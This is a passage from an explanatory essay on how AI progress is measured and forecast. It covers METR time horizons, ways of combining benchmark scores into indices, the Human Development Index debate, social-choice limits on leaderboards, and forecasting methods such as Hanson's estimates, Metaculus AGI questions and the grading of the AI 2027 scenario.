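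Lewis adds that tasks may take people exponentially longer as they get harder. An adult who has memorised the multiplication tables can answer in a second what a child has to work out, but the same adult might need weeks to solve a problem that a doctoral student finishes in an afternoon. If task times do grow this way, the exponential growth of horizons would come partly from how people work, not only from how fast AI is improving.

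The human times also depend on who does the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its times are probably too long, because its participants know less about the task than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. According to Lewis, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as these participants on tasks taken from maintaining METR's own code. If participants are slow by the same factor on every task, every horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate is unaffected, but if the factor varies between kinds of task, the growth rate changes too.

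Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes were units of general ability, this 426-minute gain would be a greater advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. That strange result is a good reason not to treat minutes that way, but they are still useful to someone deciding how long a task to delegate.

### The gap between 50 and 80 percent reliability

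From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50 percent time horizon rose by about 145 percent, but the 80 percent horizon rose by only about 40 percent, according to Lewis. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that the two had historically moved together.

The equation shows how the two horizons can grow at different rates. With natural logarithms and a slope of 1, a system with a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour. Suppose its successor has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours but a slope of only 0.5, meaning that its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Its 80 percent horizon is still 1 hour, so a user who needs 80 percent reliability would see no progress. The successor is more reliable on tasks longer than an hour but slightly less reliable on shorter ones. If every system had the same slope, the horizons would grow at the same rate at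 every reliability level.

Estimating these curves gets harder as systems succeed at most of the available tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its expanded set contains relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the set as nearly saturated. The estimates then depend more on how the data are analysed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier models' horizons by less, which also reduced the apparent speed of recent progress.

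Lewis describes an even odder effect, in which changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated 50 percent horizon by about a quarter. Those failures had flattened the fitted curve. Without them, the curve is steeper and drops below 50 percent at a shorter task length.

The choice of tasks affects the estimated growth rate too. *Time Horizon 1.1* compares estimates from the old and new task sets. Over the whole period, the 50 percent horizon doubled every 196 days on both. From 2023 onward, it doubled every 165 days on the old set and every 131 days on the new one, though both estimates are uncertain and some of the difference could be chance.

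METR's time horizons also seem to grow faster in 2024, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats this as consistent with the acceleration in its own index. Lewis doubts that the two accelerations are independent. METR's task set mixes very short software tasks with much longer ones, and the apparent acceleration begins at about the point where models had mastered the short ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, both scales may show an acceleration because testers began giving reasoning models tests that suited them. The agreement between the scales is therefore weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it appears.

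### Comparing dates instead of speeds

Some comparisons don't need equal units. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay, recommends tracking important milestones directly instead of collapsing them into a number. The dates when systems first reach these milestones can be compared because they are all on the same calendar.

The table below shows invented scores for the best available model each year. The log-odds columns show the same scores on the scale a logistic curve implies, where 50 percent becomes 0.

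| Year | Writing | Planning | Writing, log-odds | Planning, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40% | 10% | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| 2023 | 70% | 20% | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| 2024 | 85% | 40% | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| 2025 | 94% | 60% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 2026 | 98% | 75% | 3.9 | 1.1 |

From 2024 to 2026, planning gained 35 percentage points and writing gained 13, so planning advanced much faster on that scale. In log-odds, writing advanced faster, gaining 2.2 to planning's 1.5. But on either scale, writing first passed 50 percent in 2023 and planning in 2025. Any rescaling that keeps the scores in order preserves those dates, even if the rescaling differs between attributes, as long as the thresholds are rescaled with the scores.

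The order in which abilities cross their thresholds depends on where people put the thresholds. If writing counts as good enough at 90 percent and planning at 20 percent, planning reaches its threshold in 2023 and writing in 2025, which reverses the order. Each threshold therefore needs a justification from outside the test, such as the level at which an employer would trust the system with a particular job. A commenter on Lewis's essay, who is setting up a panel to judge how close AI is to a defined threshold, concedes that this problem is unsolved.

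Comparing crossing dates assumes less than domination analysis, which requires the levels of the two scales to correspond. But the dates don't show which attribute improved faster, because writing crossed first partly by starting higher. The time between two thresholds comes closer to measuring speed. If planning takes three years to go from novice to expert level and writing takes one, both durations are in years, but the comparison is only as reliable as the definitions of "novice" and "expert" in the two fields.

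Lag in months is a useful way to compare two groups of models. If the leading developers reached a certain planning score in January and a second group reached it in September, the second group was eight months behind, however much ability a point on the planning test represents. The same calculation for writing also gives a lag in months, so the two lags can be compared directly.

Researchers sometimes estimate a lag from a trend line rather than from dates, which again assumes equal units. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other when the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. That implies a gap of about four months, but only if progress on the index is steady. Even a lag taken directly from dates can mislead when the leaders stall. If they reached a score of 80 two years ago and haven't improved since, a group that reaches 80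 today is two years behind by date but has the same ability.

Percentiles of a human sample, which Burnell and colleagues propose for their ten faculties, also stay the same when test scores are rescaled, because they depend only on whether the system or each person scored higher. But equal gains in percentiles don't mean equal gains in ability, because people differ more in some abilities than in others. If nearly all adults score between 90 and 95 on a test of tracking hidden objects, a system that improves from 89 to 96 passes almost everyone. If adults' planning scores are spread evenly from 20 to 90, a 7-point gain within that range passes only a tenth of them. The system would appear to be improving much faster at tracking objects, mainly because people's scores on that test are so similar.

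## When should several attributes be combined into one number?

GPT-5's average score is 57 percent across the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0 percent because it scored zero for memory storage. The figures differ because the formulas rest on different assumptions about how much strength in one attribute can make up for weakness in another.

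### A family of means

Both formulas belong to a family called the generalised means. For *n* scores, *s*₁ to *sₙ*, and a chosen exponent *p*, the generalised mean is

((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *sₙ*^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean, and with *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but the result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

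The exponent *p* of a power mean determines how much a gain in one attribute can make up for a loss in another. Suppose a system scores 80 for mathematics and 20 for memory, and its memory score drops by one point. To keep the mean unchanged, its mathematics score has to rise by about (80/20)^(1 − *p*) points, which is 1 point under the arithmetic mean (*p* = 1), 4 under the geometric (*p* = 0) and 16 under the harmonic (*p* = −1). If only the minimum counts, no improvement in mathematics is enough.

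Each rule fits some situation. Suppose a system can research 80 reports a day or write up 20. If clients buy research and writing separately and the system splits its day evenly, it delivers 50 pieces of work a day, the arithmetic mean. If it has to research every report before writing it, each report takes 1/80 + 1/20 of a day, so it finishes 16 a day, half the harmonic mean. If one copy researches while another writes, they finish 20 a day, the minimum. The geometric mean suits attributes that multiply, such as the share of requests a system can attempt and the share of its attempts that succeed.

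This is what the family gives for GPT-5's published scores, in percent:

| Rule | All ten domains | Nine domains, without memory storage | All ten, if memory storage were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (*p* = 1) | 57 | 63 | 58 |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0 | 58 | 49 |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0 | 53 | 37 |
| Minimum | 0 | 30 | 10 |

GPT-4 also has a geometric mean of zero, so there was no progress between the two models by that measure, even though GPT-5 scored higher in seven domains and lower in none.

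Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 10 percent would lift its geometric mean from 0 to 49, while raising the score from 10 to 100 percent would only lift the mean to 61. The result therefore depends heavily on which level of ability the testers score as zero. If they added a few memory questions easy enough for GPT-5 to answer, its geometric mean could jump by tens of points without any change in the model.

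The arithmetic mean has a different weakness, which is that it assumes a point on a mathematics test is worth the same as a point on a memory test. A ranking by geometric mean avoids this problem because it stays the same if every score on one test is halved. But the geometric mean requires a true zero, a score that means no ability at all, and few tests of ability have one.

### Averaging over the choice of mean

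Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, so the arithmetic mean overstates progress. He computes the generalised mean for every exponent *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 percent to 7 percent, and GPT-5's from 58 percent (one point above the total in the table) to 24 percent.

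For any *p* of 0 or below, a single zero makes the whole mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth of full marks, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16 percent instead of zero. The test results provide no basis for choosing one floor over another, yet raising the floor to 1 percent would raise the geometric mean to about 39 percent and the averaged score from 24 to about 36 percent.

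The range of *p* matters too, since half of it lies below zero, where a zero in any domain brings the overall score close to zero. A system with full marks in nine domains and nothing in the tenth would score about 38 percent. That may be fair if the missing domain is memory. But a blind adult with full marks everywhere else would get the same score, because visual processing is one of the ten domains, and few people would accept that as a measure of the adult's general intelligence. This objection applies more to the claim that all ten domains are essential than to the formula.

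Fourati supports that claim partly with the finding that people's abilities correlate. This doesn't establish the claim, because two abilities can correlate across people and still substitute for each other within one person. He also notes that 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. This is also weak support, because a different summary would have matched an easier or harder set of puzzles. His recommendation to publish the whole curve of means alongside the average is more useful, because the curve shows readers how much the answer depends on *p*.

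### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person into one number, the Human Development Index. It used an arithmetic mean of the three until 2010, when it switched to a geometric mean so that a country could no longer make up for a loss in one component with an equal gain in another.

The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected that most users wouldn't realise what else had changed. According to his 2012 paper, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, the new formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

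The effect on longevity follows from the exchange rates above. An invented poor country has a health score of 0.60 and an income score of 0.20, and its schooling score stays fixed. Under the geometric mean, it takes about 0.03 of health to make up for losing 0.01 of income. In a rich country that scores 0.90 on both, it takes 0.01. If people in the poor country start dying younger, so that its health score falls to 0.55, while its income score rises to 0.22, its arithmetic mean falls. But its geometric mean, which was meant to stop strengths from hiding weaknesses, rises slightly even though people are dying younger.

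Francisco Rodríguez, defending the index for the Development Programme, replied that these trade-offs were not relevant to the index and that putting a money value on them was "incorrect". In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion pointed out that Rodríguez also criticised the old index for its constant trade-offs, a criticism that assumes trade-offs matter. Ravallion seems right, because any formula that combines three scores into one implies a rate at which they can be exchanged, whether or not its designers calculate it.

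Designers of an index have to check its trade-offs and its rankings separately, because sensible trade-offs don't guarantee sensible rankings. Ravallion proposed replacing the Human Development Index with an index from a family developed by Chakravarty. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, but that the Human Development Index ranks countries more sensibly. The paper traces each problem to a particular assumption and shows how to build an index that avoids both.

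### Normalising, weighting and testing

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a technical guide to building such indices. Mazziotta (2024), of the Italian Institute of Statistics, lists the handbook's ten steps in a set of slides. They start with a theoretical framework, include normalisation, weighting and aggregation, sensitivity analysis and a return to the underlying data, and end with presenting the results.

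*Normalisation* puts the indicators on a common scale, often by rescaling each one so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 100. If four systems score between 88 and 92 for reading and between 20 and 80 for planning, 4 points of reading then count as much as 60 points of planning. Adding a fifth system that scores 12 for reading would shrink that 4-point gap from 100 normalised points to 5. This could reverse the overall ranking of two of the original systems, even though their own scores had not changed.

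*Weighting* decides how much each indicator counts. Even equal weights reflect a judgment, because they depend on how the designer divided up the concept. If Hendrycks and colleagues had averaged memory storage and memory retrieval into one domain, GPT-5's arithmetic mean would be 61 percent and its geometric mean 54 percent, because the combined domain would not have scored zero. Dividing more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati took a weighted geometric mean of the five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score fell from 70 percent to 19 percent, because it scored zero on one part, adapting to unstated rules.

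*Sensitivity analysis* means repeating the calculation with other reasonable choices to see what changes. If each of the ten domains could have any weight from 5 to 15 percent, GPT-5's arithmetic mean could be anywhere from 44 to 71. The choice of mean can also change who comes first. Fourati reproduces the scores of several models on 17 benchmarks, which Google published in late 2025. Two of those models compare as follows:

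| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with the higher score | 13 | 4 |
| Arithmetic mean | 58.2 | 56.5 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| Geometric mean without ScreenSpot-Pro | 46.2 | 42.7 |

GPT-5.1 leads by arithmetic mean, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by geometric mean. The order reverses because of one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model understands what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 on it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2. That difference matters a great deal to someone who wants a model to operate a computer, but not to someone who wants help with mathematics.

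Missing data can matter even more. Mushkani (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, rates AI developers on how much the people affected by AI can influence it, giving equal weight to participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 and Anthropic 0.20, but Mushkani had evidence on only about 40 percent of the indicators for OpenAI and 28 percent for Anthropic. He recommends also publishing an interval that counts every unknown indicator as 0 at the lower end and as 1 at the upper end. If the gaps were spread evenly, OpenAI's interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. These intervals overlap so much that the missing evidence could easily change the ranking.

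### Benchmarks as elections

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies it to AI by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. The paper distinguishes *cardinal* benchmarks, which combine scores, from *ordinal* ones, which combine only each task's ranking of the models.

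Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more models, no ordinal benchmark can turn every possible set of task rankings into one consistent ranking while meeting three modest conditions. First, a model that ranks above another on every task must also rank above it overall. Second, no single task may always determine the overall ranking. Third, the overall order of two models must depend only on their relative order on each task, not on which other models are included. Ordinal benchmarks usually fail the third condition, so adding a model that nobody would choose can change which of the others ranks highest.

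Arrow's theorem shows that such problems are possible but not how common they are, so Zhang and Hardt measured seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. The more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked models, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should have been irrelevant. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a software package for measuring this, gives adding weak models as an example of such a change. Its description extends the finding to all multi-task benchmarks, which 18 cases can't establish. The pattern makes sense, though, because nearly any rule gives the same overall ranking when tasks rank models similarly, while a small change can alter it when they don't. Tasks that cover many separate attributes will tend to rank models differently, so a single ranking of systems with uneven profiles is likely to be unstable.

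*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines when the difficulty of combining metrics goes away. In each pair of models, the one that does better on most metrics ranks higher. These rankings can form a cycle. On a formal logic test, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The researchers searched for such cycles and found at least one in 51 of 57 subjects.

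Across all the combinations of models and metrics they tried, though, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94 percent of the time. It always did with three measures of accuracy, but only 81 percent of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Consistency is guaranteed if the number of metrics is odd and the models can be placed along a line, say from small to large, so that each metric ranks models highest at one point and lower the further they are from it in either direction. A consistent ranking can also exist without this guarantee. In another collection of 80 datasets, only four met any of the conditions that Gordienko and colleagues studied, but 40 had a consistent ranking. In 21 more, one model beat every other, which is enough for choosing a single model.

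Rules for combining scores also differ in how well they resist cheating. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it. On a set of 24 tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks under the arithmetic mean and 22 under the *mean win rate*, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over tasks. But the mean win rate is also one of the rules whose rankings can flip when a weak model is added, so a leaderboard's designers may have to decide which problem matters more to them.

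### The case for not combining

Some comparisons need no index. One profile *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. (Domination analysis is different: it compares attributes with each other, not whole profiles.) GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 in the ten domains, so no weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Dominance uses only the order of the scores within each attribute, so nobody has to decide how many points of mathematics a point of memory is worth.

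However, dominance often can't rank two systems, and adding attributes makes this more common. If two systems' scores were unrelated, one would be ahead in all ten domains only once in 512 comparisons. Correlation between abilities makes dominance much more common than that, but one trivial exception still rules it out. On the 17 benchmarks above, Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.1 on 16 and trailed by 0.1 points on the other. It would be silly to call those two profiles incomparable. To avoid this, analysts can ignore differences below a stated size, as long as they choose the size before looking at the results. Even then, dominance shows which system is ahead but not by how much.

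A *dashboard*, which displays the profile, always works. Aguilera Briones uses one for definitions of AGI. He rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria, such as whether anyone could test it and whether it requires breadth, and gives a written reason for each rating. He doesn't calculate a total because it would hide the disagreements he wants to show. If low, partial and high counted as 0, 1 and 2, a definition with five partial ratings would tie with one that had two high, one partial and two low, even if nobody could test the second. He also uses only three levels because he thinks a finer scale would suggest more precision than the evidence has.

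Readers of a dashboard will combine its numbers even if the publisher doesn't. Anyone who has to choose one model, or decide whether a field is making progress, must weigh the attributes somehow, and few people can keep 10 or 17 of them in mind. They may count wins, look at the attribute they know best or take a rough average. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov et al., 2022) says that even benchmark designers mostly follow "unspoken utilitarian principles" when they rank systems by average score. Critics can at least examine a published formula, which they can't do with a reader's general impression. Ravallion, for example, differentiated the formula for the Human Development Index and showed that it had devalued longevity in poor countries.

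This is a good argument for stating a rule whenever somebody has to combine the scores, but not for having one official rule. Readers weigh attributes differently partly because they have different purposes. The OECD's exposure measure allows for this by giving a separate number for each occupation. An official total would spare readers the work of weighing the attributes, but the weights would reflect the designer's purposes instead of theirs.

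### Conditions for a defensible index

The case for combining attributes into one number is strongest when a decision determines their relative weights, as when a company can put a price on errors and on checking time. No decision determines how much visual processing should count relative to memory storage, so GPT-5's score of 57 percent is much harder to interpret. The score is a reasonable summary of how many points the model earned on a published list of tasks, but not of how close it is to general intelligence.

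If an attribute is indispensable, setting a minimum score for it is usually better than using a stricter mean, such as the geometric or harmonic mean. Mushkani suggests that buyers set floors for each of his four areas as well as for the total. A floor is easy to understand and debate, while the penalty in a geometric or harmonic mean depends on where the scale begins. Above the floors, an arithmetic mean may do little harm if the units are roughly comparable.

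The conclusion must also hold under other reasonable choices of weights, scales and means. "GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4" holds under nearly all of them, and at worst a strict mean gives a tie. Whether GPT-5.1 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on the mean, so a careful publisher would report the two as too close to rank and mention ScreenSpot-Pro.

Finally, the profile and the exchange rates should appear next to the index. For example, the Human Development Index tables would show, beside each country's value, how much extra income the formula treats as making up for a lost year of life expectancy.

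## How can partial progress be used in forecasts?

If a field has covered a known share of the distance to its goal, division seems to give the date of arrival. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, applied this reasoning to AI in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012). Back at an AI conference after two decades, he estimated that the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in that time, at least in the probability-related work he knew best. The few colleagues he asked roughly agreed and hadn't noticed any acceleration.

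At that pace, the remaining 90 to 95 percent would take between 180 and 380 years. Hanson made a slightly weaker claim, that AI probably had at least a century to go at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries.

He kept asking researchers about their own fields until 2017. These are some of the answers, with the time that each implies at a steady pace:

| Field | Researcher and year | Share covered in 20 years | Years still to go |
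|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,900 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,900 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction (fitting values to a set of rules, as in timetabling) | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | 0 |

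When the share is small, a slight change in it moves the forecast date a lot. Few people could say with confidence whether a field is 5 or 10 percent of the way to its goal, yet the difference moves the date by two centuries. Specialists in the same field disagreed by at least that much. Henry Kautz gave 10 percent for language in 2016, while Cardie had given 20 percent three years earlier. Francesca Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, also gave 10 percent for her field, although Faltings thought that machines had overtaken people in it by the early 1990s.

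The method assumes that researchers know where the endpoint is, that the pace stays the same and that every percent of the distance is equally hard. Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because researchers looking back could otherwise pick out the areas that had gone well. But this doesn't define an endpoint for AI as a whole, when one field is past human level and another has barely started. The assumption of a steady pace was already doubtful by 2015 and 2016, when three of the people he asked reported that their fields had sped up in the previous few years.

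The forecast has held up poorly for language. Cardie's answer implied another 80 years, the most optimistic estimate in the table for any field that still had progress to make. Twelve years later, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on a scale based on a well-educated adult. Hanson's forecast was conditional on current rates, so a change of rate doesn't strictly refute it, but a forecast that applies only while rates stay the same is not much help for planning.

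Whether it has also failed for AI as a whole depends on the endpoint. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

### Extrapolating an index

Forecasters can also extrapolate the total score on an index. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, the total rose 30 points in 29 months, from 27 percent for GPT-4 (released March 2023) to 57 percent for GPT-5 (released August 2025). At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, so the total would reach 100 percent around the start of 2029.

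Extrapolating each of the ten domains separately gives a very different forecast. Mathematics and literacy already have full marks. On-the-spot reasoning would reach full marks in 2026, hearing in 2027, general knowledge in 2028, vision in 2029 and working memory in 2032. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve between the two models, so their trends give no date.

Adding these separate trends together gives a total of about 74 percent at the start of 2029, and the total could never pass 77 percent while the three stalled domains stayed where they were. The straight line reaches 100 percent only if the total keeps rising at the old rate, but a third of the 30 points came from mathematics and literacy, which are already at their maximum scores.

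The projected date for working memory rests on a two-point gain between two models, which is too little evidence to take the date seriously. Memory storage has stayed at zero, but it could remain there for a decade or jump next year, and forecasters can't tell which from past scores. Better evidence would come from what developers are trying and how well their prototypes work.

### Questions that need every condition to hold

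Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, runs two long-standing questions about when general AI will arrive. Both are *conjunctive*, meaning they resolve positively only when a system meets all of several conditions.

The easier question is about "weakly general" AI. Its original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four conditions that a typical college-educated person could meet. The last column below comes from Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), which summarises a March 2026 post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI.

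| Condition | What the system must do | System said to have met it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the standard set for the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 |
| Common sense | Score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | GPT-3 |
| Mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages | GPT-4 |
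| Learning a game | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984, after less than 100 hours of play | None |

By this count, AI has met three of the four conditions, but with three different systems. The question requires a single system, integrated enough to explain its exam answers or talk about the game while playing it. A newer model could probably meet the first three conditions together, though someone would have to demonstrate it. The rules also require that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to verify for a model trained on much of the internet.

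The date also depends entirely on when the last condition is met, so meeting three of four doesn't mean that 75 percent of the wait is over. People are not very good at guessing which condition will be last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test would be the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an adversary, but three years later the only condition left was the Atari game.

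The harder question, about the first "general" AI, requires a tougher Turing test. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, the test lasts two hours, and the judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and audio as well as text. The system also needs general robotic abilities, so a model that could do any desk job might still not qualify.

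In October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the forecast for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. These dates change a lot. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 that November. For weakly general AI, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast of January 2026, which has passed.

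*rocket's Shortform* argues that an adversarial Turing test makes a poor milestone. As long as an AI system's abilities are uneven, an experienced judge can target its weak spots. To pass, the system needs human-level ability in its worst domain, and by then it will probably be far beyond human level in others. On this view, the test is a conjunctive question with a very long list of conditions, and anyone waiting for it to resolve will be late in noticing the changes that matter. The argument seems right as long as the judges are good and know where to look, since a weak judge could pass a very uneven system.

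### The arithmetic of several conditions

Suppose a question has three conditions, each with a 50 percent chance of being true by 2030. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. If all three would arrive together through the same breakthrough, the chance is 50 percent. The separate forecasts are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to work out the combined chance.

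The combined date is always the date of the slowest condition, but the slowest condition may differ from one possible future to another. Here are three futures, all equally likely, with invented dates:

| Future | Conversation | Game | Robotics | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2029 | 2035 | 2035 |
| B | 2028 | 2034 | 2029 | 2034 |
| C | 2036 | 2028 | 2029 | 2036 |
| **Median** | **2028** | **2029** | **2029** | **2035** |

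Each of the three conditions has a median date of 2029 or earlier, but the median date for meeting all three is 2035. In each possible future some condition is delayed, and which one varies. A forecaster who uses the median of the hardest condition will therefore tend to predict too early a date. If the three conditions are independent and equally likely to be met by any given date, the chance of meeting all three reaches 50 percent only when the chance of meeting each one reaches about 79 percent.

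In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of November 2027. That question requires the system to learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median of April 2026 for learning the game in under 30 minutes, a much stricter limit. The gap of about a year and a half suggests that forecasters may not have seen the game as the last obstacle.

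There are innocent explanations. A specialised game-playing program might satisfy the Atari question but could never satisfy the general one. Someone also has to choose to test a general model on a forty-year-old game, and some forecasters may doubt that a model has met the other conditions. The two groups of forecasters may also disagree, since 62 people had answered the Atari question and about 1,700 the general one.

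### Grading a scenario by its pace

Another approach is to write down a whole trajectory in advance and then measure how fast actual progress follows it. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*, with predictions for many measures, including test scores and company revenue. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for the first year with what happened.

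For each quantity, the group estimated a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is going half as fast. Some of the raw comparisons were as follows:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
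| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

There is more than one way to get a multiplier out of such figures. The valuation took about six months from publication instead of two, which makes a pace of one third. The SWE-bench score started at 72 percent and gained 2.5 of the expected 13 points, or about one fifth. The first sum compares times and the second compares amounts, and they would agree only if the scenario's path were a straight line. (These are simple illustrations, and the group's own figures may differ.)

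The multipliers vary widely. Measured by METR's 80 percent time horizon, AI was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the group originally published, which contained an error. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace. The lowest multiplier, 0.17, was for *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software research at AI companies.

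That last figure is less alarming, or less reassuring, than it looks, because it was measured from an estimate for early 2025 that the AI Futures Project later judged too high. In a reply to a reader, the group explained that it had made that estimate before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025, made after the correction, was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. At Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed the figure mostly to this change of mind about the level of uplift, not to the rate at which uplift grew. Like Hanson's method, this one needs a known endpoint, but it also needs a known starting point.

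The group concluded that overall quantitative progress was running at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. It got between 58 and 66 percent by combining categories of prediction, such as computing power or revenue and valuation. Combining the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The group preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and it was more interested in what that power could achieve than in how much there would be. This reason is sensible, and the group published both sets of figures. But the choice changes the estimate considerably, and the argument for it depends on what one thinks drives AI progress.

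At 65 percent of the pace, the scenario's one-year move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which shifts the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Its members make their own forecasts rather than simply adopting these dates. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

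The aggregate also reflects progress only up to the date of grading. The revenue and valuation predictions together scored about 80 percent when the group graded them. According to the grader's later comments at Second Thoughts, revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario and valuation has roughly caught up, so this category would score higher today.

Grading a scenario this way improves on Hanson's calculation because the forecasters committed to dates and amounts before they knew the results. But it still applies one multiplier, the 65 percent average, to the whole path, and the leap to superintelligence may depend mainly on an attribute that is advancing at a different pace. If it depends mainly on coding ability, the relevant pace may be the 1.04 for time horizons, and the leap would take about a year. If it depends on how much AI speeds up research, and the 17 percent figure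 is right, the leap would take about six years.

### Expert panels and demanding definitions

Expert surveys give much later dates for AGI than Metaculus. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports that the median expert on its panel put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of past predictions) in 2047. To count as AGI in this survey, AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That sets hundreds of conditions, and the question stays unresolved if AI falls short in even one occupation.

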